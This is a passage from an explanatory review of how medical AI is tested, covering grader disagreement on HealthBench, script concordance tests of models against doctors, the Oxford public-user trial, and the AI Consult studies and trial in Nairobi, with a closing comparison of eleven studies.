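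That last figure includes both disagreement between doctors and real differences between replies that both doctors noticed, such as one reply mentioning a danger sign that another omits. The paper's figures allow a rough split between the two. With two graders per case, the variance between them is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 60% of the variation comes from doctors judging the same reply differently. Most of the remaining 20 or so points in the case-level share are probably real differences between replies.

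Borgohain and Mariathas also modelled the disagreement and found that the rubric item explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it. Removing the judgements of the seven most unusual doctors changed the overall rate by 0.06 percentage points. A doctor's apparent specialty made no detectable difference, though the researchers had to guess specialties from the cases each doctor graded. A program trained on the full text of each case could not predict which cases the doctors would disagree on.

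These disagreements mostly cancel out over thousands of items, because they are scattered and few doctors are consistently strict or lenient. OpenAI would probably have got nearly the same overall scores from a different group of doctors with similar training. But one failed item is weak evidence that a reply was bad, because a second doctor might well have passed the reply.

The clearest predictor of disagreement was missing information. Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or left out something important. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where medicine has no settled answer, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. Better-written questions might therefore reduce disagreement, but missing or ambiguous information explains only about 3% of the variation. Disagreement also varied somewhat by topic. Doctors disagreed on 30.0% of cases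 about whether a reply asked for enough context and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. The three doctors in the ChatGPT Health study agreed much better about urgency, but they had worked from a shared file of guidelines.

### What ceiling the disagreement sets

When two doctors disagree, any grader has to contradict one of them, so even a grader who knew every judgement in advance could match only about 89% of the judgements. HealthBench measures its grader with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". By the same arithmetic, the highest possible macro-F1 is about 0.86, and a typical second doctor would get about 0.68.

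GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check and got 0.707. The model therefore agrees with a doctor about as well as another doctor does. Borgohain and Mariathas go slightly further and suggest that disagreement between doctors mechanically caps the score at around this level. A better grader could reach the rough ceiling of 0.86, but only by predicting quirks in individual judgements.

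The check also covered only the consensus items, while most of a HealthBench score comes from items that apply to a single conversation. Those items may be easier to grade, because they can be as specific as naming a drug, or harder, because no second doctor had to confirm that they were clear.

Some of the disagreement may come from doctors who would change their minds if they saw the same case again. No doctor graded a case twice, so the HealthBench data can't show how often this happens. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. More graders per case would give a more reliable answer if HealthBench's doctors were similarly inconsistent, but would only give a more precise measure of the split if they hold different views of what patients need.

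### Script concordance tests

In a script concordance test, each question describes a patient and proposes a diagnosis or a treatment. It then adds a new finding, and the test-taker chooses a number from −2 to +2 to show how much more or less likely the finding makes the proposal. A panel of experts has already answered the same questions, and their most popular answer earns one point. Any other answer earns the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular one.

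Suppose a woman has sudden shortness of breath and the proposed diagnosis is a blood clot in the lung. The new finding is that she took a long flight last week. Ten experts answer as follows.

| Answer | Experts who chose it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| −2 or −1 (less likely) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (no change) | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| +1 (more likely) | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| +2 (much more likely) | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

A perfect score requires choosing the most popular answer to every question, which very few experts do. A doctor who answered such questions with the same spread as this panel would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or 77%, so that score does not mean that the doctor got 23% of the questions wrong.

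Scores do rise with experience. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports average scores of 52 for medical students, 71 for residents and 77 for specialists. The researchers had cut the test from 90 questions to 70 to improve it. Such trimming is common. *Contribution of an Early Internal Medicine Rotation to the Clinical Reasoning Learning* describes a French test for new residents that kept 60 of its 75 questions after 18 experts had answered them. Trimming usually removes questions that don't fit the rest of the test, so the remaining ones may suit people who think like the panel.

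### Models against students, residents and attendings

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues collected 750 of these questions from ten sets and gave them to ten language models. They published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. For comparison, they had the scores of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attendings. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives these scores for five of the models:

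| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attendings. McCoy's team had tested only four models in its preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, and was already surprised that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o. o1-preview had scored far higher than GPT-4 on the rubrics in the *Science* study. These models are now old, so the scores are more useful for comparing the two kinds of test than for judging current AI.

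PcMED Project reports that the reasoning models chose the ends of the scale too often. The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) reports that some changes meant to improve models' reasoning made this overconfidence worse. McCoy told The Gateway (*Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*) that the models were especially bad with red herrings. About 30% of the questions added a finding that should not change the diagnosis, and the models treated it as significant about 90% of the time.

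Some of this overconfidence may come from how a test-taker uses the scale. In the example above, seven of the ten experts thought that the flight made a clot more likely. A model that answered +2 would agree with them on the direction but earn only 0.17 points, while a test-taker who thought the flight was irrelevant would earn 0.5. If the scorers combined +1 and +2 into a single "more likely" answer, the model would earn 1 point and the other test-taker 0.43. *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* (Goos, Schubach and colleagues, 2016) notes that researchers have proposed several scoring methods, which reflect different ideas of what the test measures.

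Errors on the red herrings are harder to explain away. A model that raises or lowers its estimate because of irrelevant information has misjudged whether the finding matters, and merging +1 with +2 would not correct this. A doctor who did the same on a ward might order needless tests or drop the right diagnosis.

### Why doctors do better on this test

Doctors lose points on HealthBench for leaving things out, but they answer a script concordance question with a single number. They don't have to type a long reply or guess what a rubric's author had in mind, and a model gains nothing from being able to list twenty considerations in a few seconds. This difference in format probably explains much of the reversal between the two tests.

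The standard also favours doctors because it consists of doctors' answers. Attendings trained in similar hospitals with similar textbooks, so they are likely to share the panel's habits, including its mistakes. They may also agree with the panel on how strong a finding must be to deserve a rating of 2, which a model has to guess.

An attending who sat on the panel would have a further advantage, because the scoring counts the doctor's own vote. The ten experts in the example average 77% when scored against the whole panel. If each expert's own vote is removed, the average falls to 70%, because the one expert who chose +2 earns nothing and the three who chose 0 earn a third of a point each. Researchers who use panel members as the human baseline should therefore leave out each member's own answer when scoring that member.

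### Whether the majority should be the target

Research can sometimes settle how much a finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis. In the probability experiment in the *Science* study, clinicians put the chance of heart disease after a positive stress test far above the range from published research, while o1-preview's estimate fell inside it. A panel of such clinicians would probably have said that a positive test made heart disease much more likely, so o1-preview could have lost points for a correct answer. For questions like this, researchers can calculate the answer from studies of the test's accuracy, which is a better standard than the panel's majority answer.

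Other questions have no such answer. Whether a frail patient's poor appetite makes an operation a worse idea, for example, depends partly on values and on experience that nobody has quantified. For these questions, the spread of expert opinion may be the best standard available, and a test that gives some credit for minority answers is fairer than one that accepts only one answer. A high score still shows only that a test-taker judges as experienced doctors do, not that those judgments are correct. Such agreement is useful to know about if doctors will have to work with a model's advice.

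HealthBench has the opposite weakness, because a reply can lose as many points for omitting an item that only three doctors in ten would want as for omitting one that all ten would want. OpenAI could reduce this problem by asking several doctors whether they would require each item, then weighting its points by the share who say yes. Doctors' own replies would probably score higher under that rule, since the items they leave out are likely to be those the fewest colleagues consider necessary.

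## What happens to users and patients: a British trial and clinics in Nairobi

HealthBench and the script concordance tests score only the answers. For the advice to help in real use, a person also has to describe the problem, understand the reply and act on it. Some researchers have therefore measured what people did with AI advice, or what happened to their health afterwards.

### A trial with members of the public

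In February 2026, Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues at Oxford published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* in *Nature Medicine*. They recruited 1,298 people, whom the Oxford Internet Institute describes as representative of UK adults. Participants read a medical scenario as if it were their own, then had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

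Healthcare Digital's *Oxford University* reports that some doctors drafted the ten scenarios and other clinicians supplied the diagnoses. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* adds that the physicians agreed unanimously on the correct conditions and level of care. In one scenario, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a severe headache on an evening out. Looking down hurts, he drinks regularly, and he has just finished stressful exams. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) and should go to an emergency department immediately.

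The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table combines the models' own scores, from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, with the participants' scores, from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* and Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026).

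| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People using other methods | 47.0% | About 43% |

People with a chatbot were worse at naming the condition than people without one, but they chose the right level of care about as often. Choosing the right care matters more to a patient, since someone who mistakes a brain haemorrhage for meningitis but goes to hospital at once still gets to the right place. Payne says in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) that asking a chatbot about symptoms "can be dangerous". Some of the conversations support this, but on average participants who used a chatbot made no worse decisions about care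 than those who didn't.

VentureBeat also reports that the control group was 76% more likely to identify the condition. But 47.0% is 36% more than 34.5%, so the 76% probably comes from a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities.

### Where the information was lost

In the chat logs, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with participants, compared with 94.7% of cases when it read the whole scenario. At most 34.5% of participants then gave a relevant condition as their answer. The rate therefore fell by about 29 points before GPT-4o made its suggestions, and by at least 31 more between its suggestions and the participants' answers.

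The first loss happened partly because participants left out details. One person with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that seemed to follow a takeaway, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two participants who told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told that person to go to hospital. The other had a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, says nobody knows why the small change mattered so much. But doctors who suspect a brain haemorrhage listen for sudden onset and "worst ever", and a doctor who heard only "terrible" would have asked how quickly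 the pain came on.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's own account and a tidy written case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. In an old outpatient study the paper cites, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients.

The second loss is harder to blame on the models' questioning, because the right answer was already on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and participants gave an average of 1.33 in their answers. Someone picking that many at random would keep any one suggestion about 60% of the time. Since 65% to 73% of conversations included a relevant condition, random picking would have produced a relevant answer in roughly 40% of cases. The participants did slightly worse. The estimate is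 rough, because some participants probably gave conditions the model never mentioned, but it suggests that they could hardly tell good suggestions from bad ones.

The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, instructed to use simple words and no medical knowledge. These simulated participants identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. A language model probably can't ignore its medical knowledge when instructed to, so it describes symptoms more usefully than a layperson and recognises the right diagnosis when it is suggested. Benchmarks that use a model as the patient may therefore overestimate how well a system would work with the public.

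The trial's participants were not ill, and a person with a blinding headache might describe it worse than someone reading about it, or might take the advice more seriously. The Decoder points out that the team accessed the models directly, without the instructions that products such as ChatGPT add, and did not test reasoning models. All three models date from 2024. In heise online's article, Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg objects to the word "alone" for the tests without participants, since people with experience of language models probably wrote the prompts. The trial therefore compares skilled with unskilled users as much as it compares a model with and without a person.

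Skilled users do benefit more from the models. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors in dermatology answer questions before and after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors who were wrong when the AI was right switched to the right answer 64% of the time.

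The AI could also mislead doctors. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the questions with a misleading source may have been harder. Still, a test of the AI alone would score all of these wrong answers the same, whether or not they would have persuaded a doctor.

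### AI Consult in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of an AI tool, AI Consult, with real patients at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. AI Consult checks a clinician's notes in the background during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for a moderate concern, which the clinician can ignore. For a serious problem, it shows a red warning that the clinician has to read before continuing. In one example, a red warning led a clinician to drop an unnecessary antibiotic.

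Penda built the tool with the supplier of its medical records software, and it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Ten of the study's 18 authors work for Penda and seven for OpenAI, so nearly all had an interest in the result.

The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics, and about half of the clinicians had AI Consult. Independent physicians read the notes, with patients' identities removed, and rated whether the clinician had made errors. The clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

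Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a larger effect than the physicians' ratings did, with 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the model that gave the advice, so it may have been more likely to agree with that advice.

The physicians could judge only what the clinician had written down. AI Consult warns clinicians when the notes lack vital signs or important parts of the history, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. For example, if a clinician asked about a fever but recorded it only when the tool prompted them, the physicians would rate the same care higher with the tool.

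### Two outcomes from the same visits

Penda's staff also phoned patients afterwards, as they routinely do. Of the patients whose clinicians had AI Consult, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

From the physicians' ratings, Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. The phone calls in the same study did not show any benefit to patients.

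The study's two measures, physician-rated errors and patient-reported recovery, gave very different results. Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100. If that was a 13% reduction, physicians must have found treatment errors in about 55% of visits without the tool, yet about 96% of those patients said they felt better. Most conditions that bring people to a clinic get better anyway, and many of the errors, such as failing to plan a follow-up visit, would not have made the patient feel worse that week.

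The phone calls do not show that the tool is useless, because the study was too small to detect the difference it found. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

Detecting a difference between 4.3% and 3.8% takes about 24,400 patients per group. Patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. A later trial at Penda assumed that this raises the number needed by half, to about 73,000 in total. The earlier study had fewer than 40,000 visits, and some patients will not have answered the phone.

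The fall from 4.3% to 3.8% is a 12% reduction, close to the 13% reduction in treatment errors. This is what one would expect if fewer errors led to proportionately fewer patients failing to recover, but chance could easily produce a fall of this size even if the tool made no difference.

### The randomised trial of the same tool

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of AI Consult, with a patient outcome as the primary outcome. Three of the researchers are from Penda and none are from OpenAI. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of the officers' patients between April and July 2025.

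The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians from a panel of six then decided whether each reported event counted, and a third settled any disagreement they could not resolve. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in. Even this patient outcome therefore depended partly on physicians' judgement, though they judged a much narrower question than whether a whole visit was good.

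Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher).

The raw figures slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted ones favour the AI. The researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, so the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, and another had 90 and 585. If the AI group had more patients at clinics where treatment fails more often, the raw comparison would be biased against the tool. The adjustment is reasonable, but the result is not firm because its direction depends on that adjustment.

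The panel's ratings of the notes differed much more clearly between the groups. In 2,000 visits, clinicians with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. These ratings are surrogate outcomes, measures that stand in for what matters to patients. They improved significantly, while treatment failure did not. Agweyu and colleagues regard the better ratings as strong evidence of better care. However, the software let clinicians copy the AI's suggestions into the notes, so a better treatment plan may not have been the clinician's own idea, and the patient may not have received it. Prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not differ significantly between the groups, and patients were equally satisfied.

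The trial also examined whether clinicians followed the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. So here too, good advice was often not followed fully, even though trained clinicians received it.

Whether the advice is judged safe depends on who reviews it. Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 responses from an earlier version of AI Consult and found none that were unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a tool, probably AI Consult, used in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Its panel of physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%). If that was the true rate, only about one in 3,000 samples of 100 would contain no harmful responses. Chance is therefore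 an unlikely explanation, and the two groups probably defined harm differently or reviewed different things. Of the 115 harmful recommendations the panel found, 67 reached the final notes.

### Other trials with patient outcomes

Few trials published in 2026 measured patients' health after they used generative AI, and the results vary. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes an American trial, published in *JAMA Network Open*, of 400 pregnant women and new parents from ethnic minorities. Half got access to a maternal health chatbot and half got monthly children's books. After a year, the groups' anxiety scores differed by 0.10 points on a 21-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96) and their depression scores by −0.23 points on a 27-point scale (−1.05 to 0.59). Emergency visits and postpartum check-ups did not differ significantly either.

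This null result is more informative than the one in Nairobi because the intervals exclude an average improvement of more than about one point on either scale, a change few patients would notice. Four hundred people were enough for this precision because everyone has an anxiety score, whereas only 2% of Penda's patients had a treatment failure. However, the trial measured the effect of being offered the chatbot, not the quality of its advice to those who used it.

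ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports on a second trial in the same journal, in which distressed university students had lower anxiety after 12 weeks with a conversational AI platform than after face-to-face group therapy. The two trials differ in patients, purpose and comparison group, so their results do not contradict each other.

Other trials have chosen outcomes that do not measure health. Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, randomised 45 dialysis patients in South Korea to a chatbot that used their own clinical data, one that did not, or standard care. The primary outcome was how much information patients said they still needed after four weeks. The personalised chatbot did better than the general one on medication and diet, but did not differ significantly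 from standard care on either. The trial provides little evidence about health, because a patient can feel well informed and still eat too much potassium. The researchers present it as a pilot and propose a larger trial.

The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Chronic Disease Care* also found clearer gains in knowledge and self-management than in physical measures. One older, rule-based chatbot improved patients' knowledge of blood pressure but did not make their home readings agree better with those from a portable monitor.

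AI can affect whether patients die. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which software read ECGs and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without. The software was not generative AI, and it did one narrow task in a hospital, where deaths are common enough to compare between groups.

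### What outcomes can and cannot settle

Outcomes are arguably the best reference standard. They do not depend on a panel of doctors, who can make mistakes and may share errors with the doctors under test. They also reflect what a test of the model alone leaves out, such as whether the patient mentioned the symptom, whether the clinician read the warning and whether the extra test did harm. If researchers assign enough people at random, other influences on recovery should be about equal in both groups.

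The main drawback of this approach is the number of patients it requires. The table shows how many a trial would need to detect a 15% reduction in each of four outcomes from the Penda studies, which is about the size of the effect on errors that Korom and colleagues found. The calculations use the formula above, with the same allowance for patients who share a clinician.

| Outcome | Rate without AI | Patients needed |
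|---|---|---|
| Treatment error, as rated by physicians | About 55% | 1,700 |
| Patient not feeling better | 4.3% | 43,000 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 95,000 |
| Hospital admission or death within 14 days | 0.4% | 530,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. A tool that cut errors by 15% was unlikely to halve treatment failure, so the trial had little chance of a significant result. Simulations after the first results suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events would require more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

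Outcomes also depend on more than the advice. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a choice between measures that researchers can clearly attribute to the model and measures that matter more, such as mortality, which many other things affect. A patient in Nairobi may fail to recover because the right drug was too expensive. Penda had also been auditing its clinicians and giving them feedback for years, which left less for the tool to improve.

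Such trials are also slow. The maternal health trial enrolled its first participants in October 2023, finished follow-up in December 2025 and was published in November 2026. The Nairobi trial was much quicker, but its results on GPT-4o still appeared almost a year after the last patient enrolled. Its 14-day outcomes also could not capture long-term benefits. If AI Consult helped a clinician notice high blood pressure, for example, that might prevent a stroke ten years later.

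For conditions like that, a physical measurement is probably a better choice than a panel's rating or a distant outcome. Blood pressure needs no panel to interpret it, responds to treatment within weeks and has a well-established link to strokes. Every patient has a reading, so a trial needs far fewer people than one that measures a distant outcome. If readings vary between patients with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 300 patients are enough to detect an average difference of 5, before adjusting for patients who share clinicians. *Digital Educational Strategies to Implement Evidence-Based Care for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, a review from March 2026, found no trial showing that generative AI improves blood pressure or cholesterol.

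## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares eleven tests of medical AI by the choices behind them and gives the main result of each.

| Study | Cases | Source of the right answer | Comparator | Grader | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency | 76 patients in Boston | Two doctors who read the full records | Two attendings who read the same notes as the AI | The same two doctors, blinded | Correct diagnosis in a short list | At triage, AI 67%, doctors 55% and 50% |
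| Brodeur and colleagues, Grey Matters | 5 written cases | Rubrics from expert panels | Doctors without AI, from an earlier trial | Different doctors for each side | Share of rubric points | AI 89%, doctors 34% |
| Nori and colleagues | 304 CPCs | Published diagnosis | 21 generalists without references | Automated judge | One final diagnosis | AI 80%, doctors 20% |
| Tu and colleagues | 159 scenarios with actors | The script | 20 primary care doctors, typing | Specialists | Correct diagnosis in a list, and ratings of the consultation | AI ahead on diagnosis and most ratings |
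| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 60 vignettes | Three doctors using guidelines | None | None needed | Level of urgency | AI under-triaged 52% of emergencies |
| Bassett and colleagues | 300 hospital patients in Johannesburg | Pairs of specialists | Diagnoses the ward had recorded | Three automated judges | Quality score from 1 to 5 | AI ahead by 0.85, or 0.44 after correction |
| Zeltzer and colleagues | 461 online urgent care visits | Reviewers who read both recommendations | The treating doctors | The same reviewers | Recommendation graded optimal | AI 77%, doctors 67% |
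| Hicks and colleagues | 525 tasks from doctors' chats | Rubrics by at least three doctors | Specialists with web access | Automated judge | Rubric score | OpenAI's clinical product 59, doctors 44 |
| McCoy and colleagues | 750 script concordance questions | The spread of a panel's answers | Students, residents and attendings | A formula | Agreement with the panel | Best model 68%, below attendings |
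| Bean and colleagues | 10 scenarios, 1,298 members of the public | Doctors' unanimous view | People using search or other usual methods | Match with the doctors' answers | Condition named, care chosen | AI users worse on the condition, level on care |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 9,691 patients in Nairobi | What happened within 14 days | Clinicians without the tool | Two physicians, blinded | Treatment failure | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without, not significant |

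### Choices that change the AI's lead

The rows differ in many ways at once, including the age of the models, so comparing them can only suggest what caused a difference. Better evidence comes from studies in which researchers changed one choice and little else. Three such changes each narrowed the AI's lead without removing it. When Microsoft let doctors use textbooks and search, the lead fell from 61 points to 47. When Google let both sides speak instead of type, AMIE's lead on the whole rubric fell from 17 points to 7. In Johannesburg, converting the automated judges' marks to the specialists' scale roughly halved the lead.

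A firmer reference standard does not by itself shrink AI's lead over clinicians. Microsoft's study used published diagnoses, among the firmest standards in the table, and found the widest lead, about 60 points. Soft standards were used both on Grey Matters, where AI led by 55 points in median score, and in the only test in which attendings beat every model. The kind of answer a soft standard rewards seems to matter more than how soft the standard is. A rubric without penalties rewards completeness, while a script concordance test rewards thinking like a panel of doctors.

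Rubrics do not always give models a wide lead over doctors. In HealthBench Professional, the general-purpose models ranged from about 8 points behind the doctors to 4 ahead, though the choice of tasks probably put the models at a disadvantage.

Completeness also helped the AI in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, which compared ward-round notes for patients with acute poisoning. DeepSeek's model averaged a near-perfect 4.98 for listing alternative diagnoses, but the physicians scored significantly higher on the current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to put the correct diagnosis among the alternatives instead of listing it first.

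Changing the rule for counting an answer as correct can shift a score by more than most of the leads in the table. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, GPT-4 listed ten diagnoses for each of 392 published cases. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 86.7% of cases and first in 54.6%. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* used a strict rule that accepted only an exact match, so naming the right family of diseases earned no credit. The paper acknowledges that this probably understates the accuracy of both the AI and the doctors, since the right family may be enough to get a patient to a specialist centre.

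The choice of doctor also affects the result. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* reports that the models matched or beat a mid-career physician overall on a prenatal diagnosis examination, but that even the best model trailed the chief physician by up to 25 points on the questions that described a patient. A study that recruited only one of these doctors could have concluded that the models match physicians or that they fall short, depending on which doctor it chose.

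The AI's leads are mostly smaller on real patients. They were 12 and 17 points over the two Boston doctors, 10 points in Los Angeles and about half a point out of five in Johannesburg. In Los Angeles and Johannesburg, the doctors had spoken to the patients but the AI had not. An exception is Microsoft's system, which led by 33 points on real emergency admissions.

AI's lead can disappear when the outcome depends on how someone uses its advice, as in the Oxford trial and for treatment failure in Nairobi. The user's skill seems to explain some of this, since medical students with a language model did far better on rheumatology cases than students without one.

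### Choices that mostly add noise

When graders do not know who wrote what, disagreement between them mostly makes the difference between AI and clinicians harder to see. It seems to have had little other effect in the Boston emergency experiment and in HealthBench.

Replacing doctors with an automated judge may also add only noise. Buckley and colleagues, for example, regraded five studies this way and got much the same findings. But it can add bias when the two sides' answers look different, such as when a model writes full paragraphs and a ward doctor writes brief notes. *AI Consilium* reviews other research suggesting that how well automated judges agree with people also depends on the task. Judges agreed closely with people on summaries of clinical notes. On real patient cases, ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. In a third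 comparison, the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Researchers therefore need to check a judge on each criterion separately, because good average agreement can hide a criterion on which the judge is unreliable.

Using few cases also does not bias the result in a particular direction, but it can cause large errors. The 52% under-triage figure came from two scenarios, and the comparison between the AI and the Johannesburg specialists used 20 patients. Different cases could have changed either result considerably.

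### A pooled comparison from the GPT-4 era

Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI*, pooled 83 studies published between June 2018 and June 2024, most of them about GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The models averaged 52.1% accuracy (95% confidence interval 47.0% to 57.1%). That figure is now out of date, because far stronger models have replaced the ones tested. It also combines results from very different tasks, from choosing among options to naming a disease in free text.

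The comparison with doctors is more useful here because Takita and colleagues split the doctors by experience, classing trainees and residents as non-experts and more senior doctors as experts.

| Comparator | Doctors' lead over AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doctors | 9.9 points | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-experts | 0.6 points | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Experts | 15.8 points | 4.4 to 27.1 |

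The difference between the last two rows does not isolate the effect of experience, because the experts and non-experts were mostly compared with different models on different cases. Only 17 of the 83 studies included doctors. Three of those, all in radiology, tested both groups, while eight tested only experts and six tested only non-experts. One of the expert-only studies compared doctors with Llama 2 and other weak open models on detailed hospital records, a hard task for those models. Takita and colleagues adjusted for specialty and type of task, but that cannot fully make up for the lack of shared cases.

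"Expert" is also a broad category. The generalists whom Microsoft's system beat by 60 points had a median of 12 years' experience and would count as experts. Shan (2025) reviewed 30 studies and also concluded that the models were less accurate than clinicians, but the tests in the table show how much this comparison depends on what the clinicians had to do.

Takita and colleagues assessed the studies with PROBAST, a tool for judging the risk of bias in research on prediction models, and rated 63 of the 83 (76%) as high risk. The main reasons were small sets of cases, in some studies as few as six, and undisclosed training data, which made it impossible to rule out that a model had already seen the answers. They rated most studies as low risk for how the outcome was determined, which is unsurprising because many of the studies used journal quizzes and published cases with a known answer. The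 high-risk ratings therefore mainly reflect sample size and possible contamination, not problems with reference standards. Results from the low-risk studies alone were similar, though the reviewers found signs of publication bias (p = 0.045).

### How rarely tests use real patients

Four of the eleven studies in the table involved real patients, a much larger share than usual. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* summarises a review by Bedi and colleagues of 519 evaluations published between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5% of those evaluations used real patient data. About 95% measured accuracy, while 1.2% measured calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

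More specialised reviews report higher shares of studies using real patient data, but their scopes differ too much to establish a trend. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* counts 45 of 187 studies (24%) that used such data, and another 48 that did not describe their methods well enough to tell. Only 63 compared the models with ophthalmologists. In *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, the share is 32% of 31 studies.

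Studies of real patients often use a weaker reference standard. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* covers 31 studies with 3,845 patients. In 29 of the studies, researchers scored the AI against the decisions of the hospital's own tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on a cancer patient's treatment. An AI can match the board in such a study but cannot beat it. Written cases avoid this problem and can include rare emergencies that a random sample of patients might miss. However, *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* notes that experts usually write too few cases to represent the variety of people who seek care.

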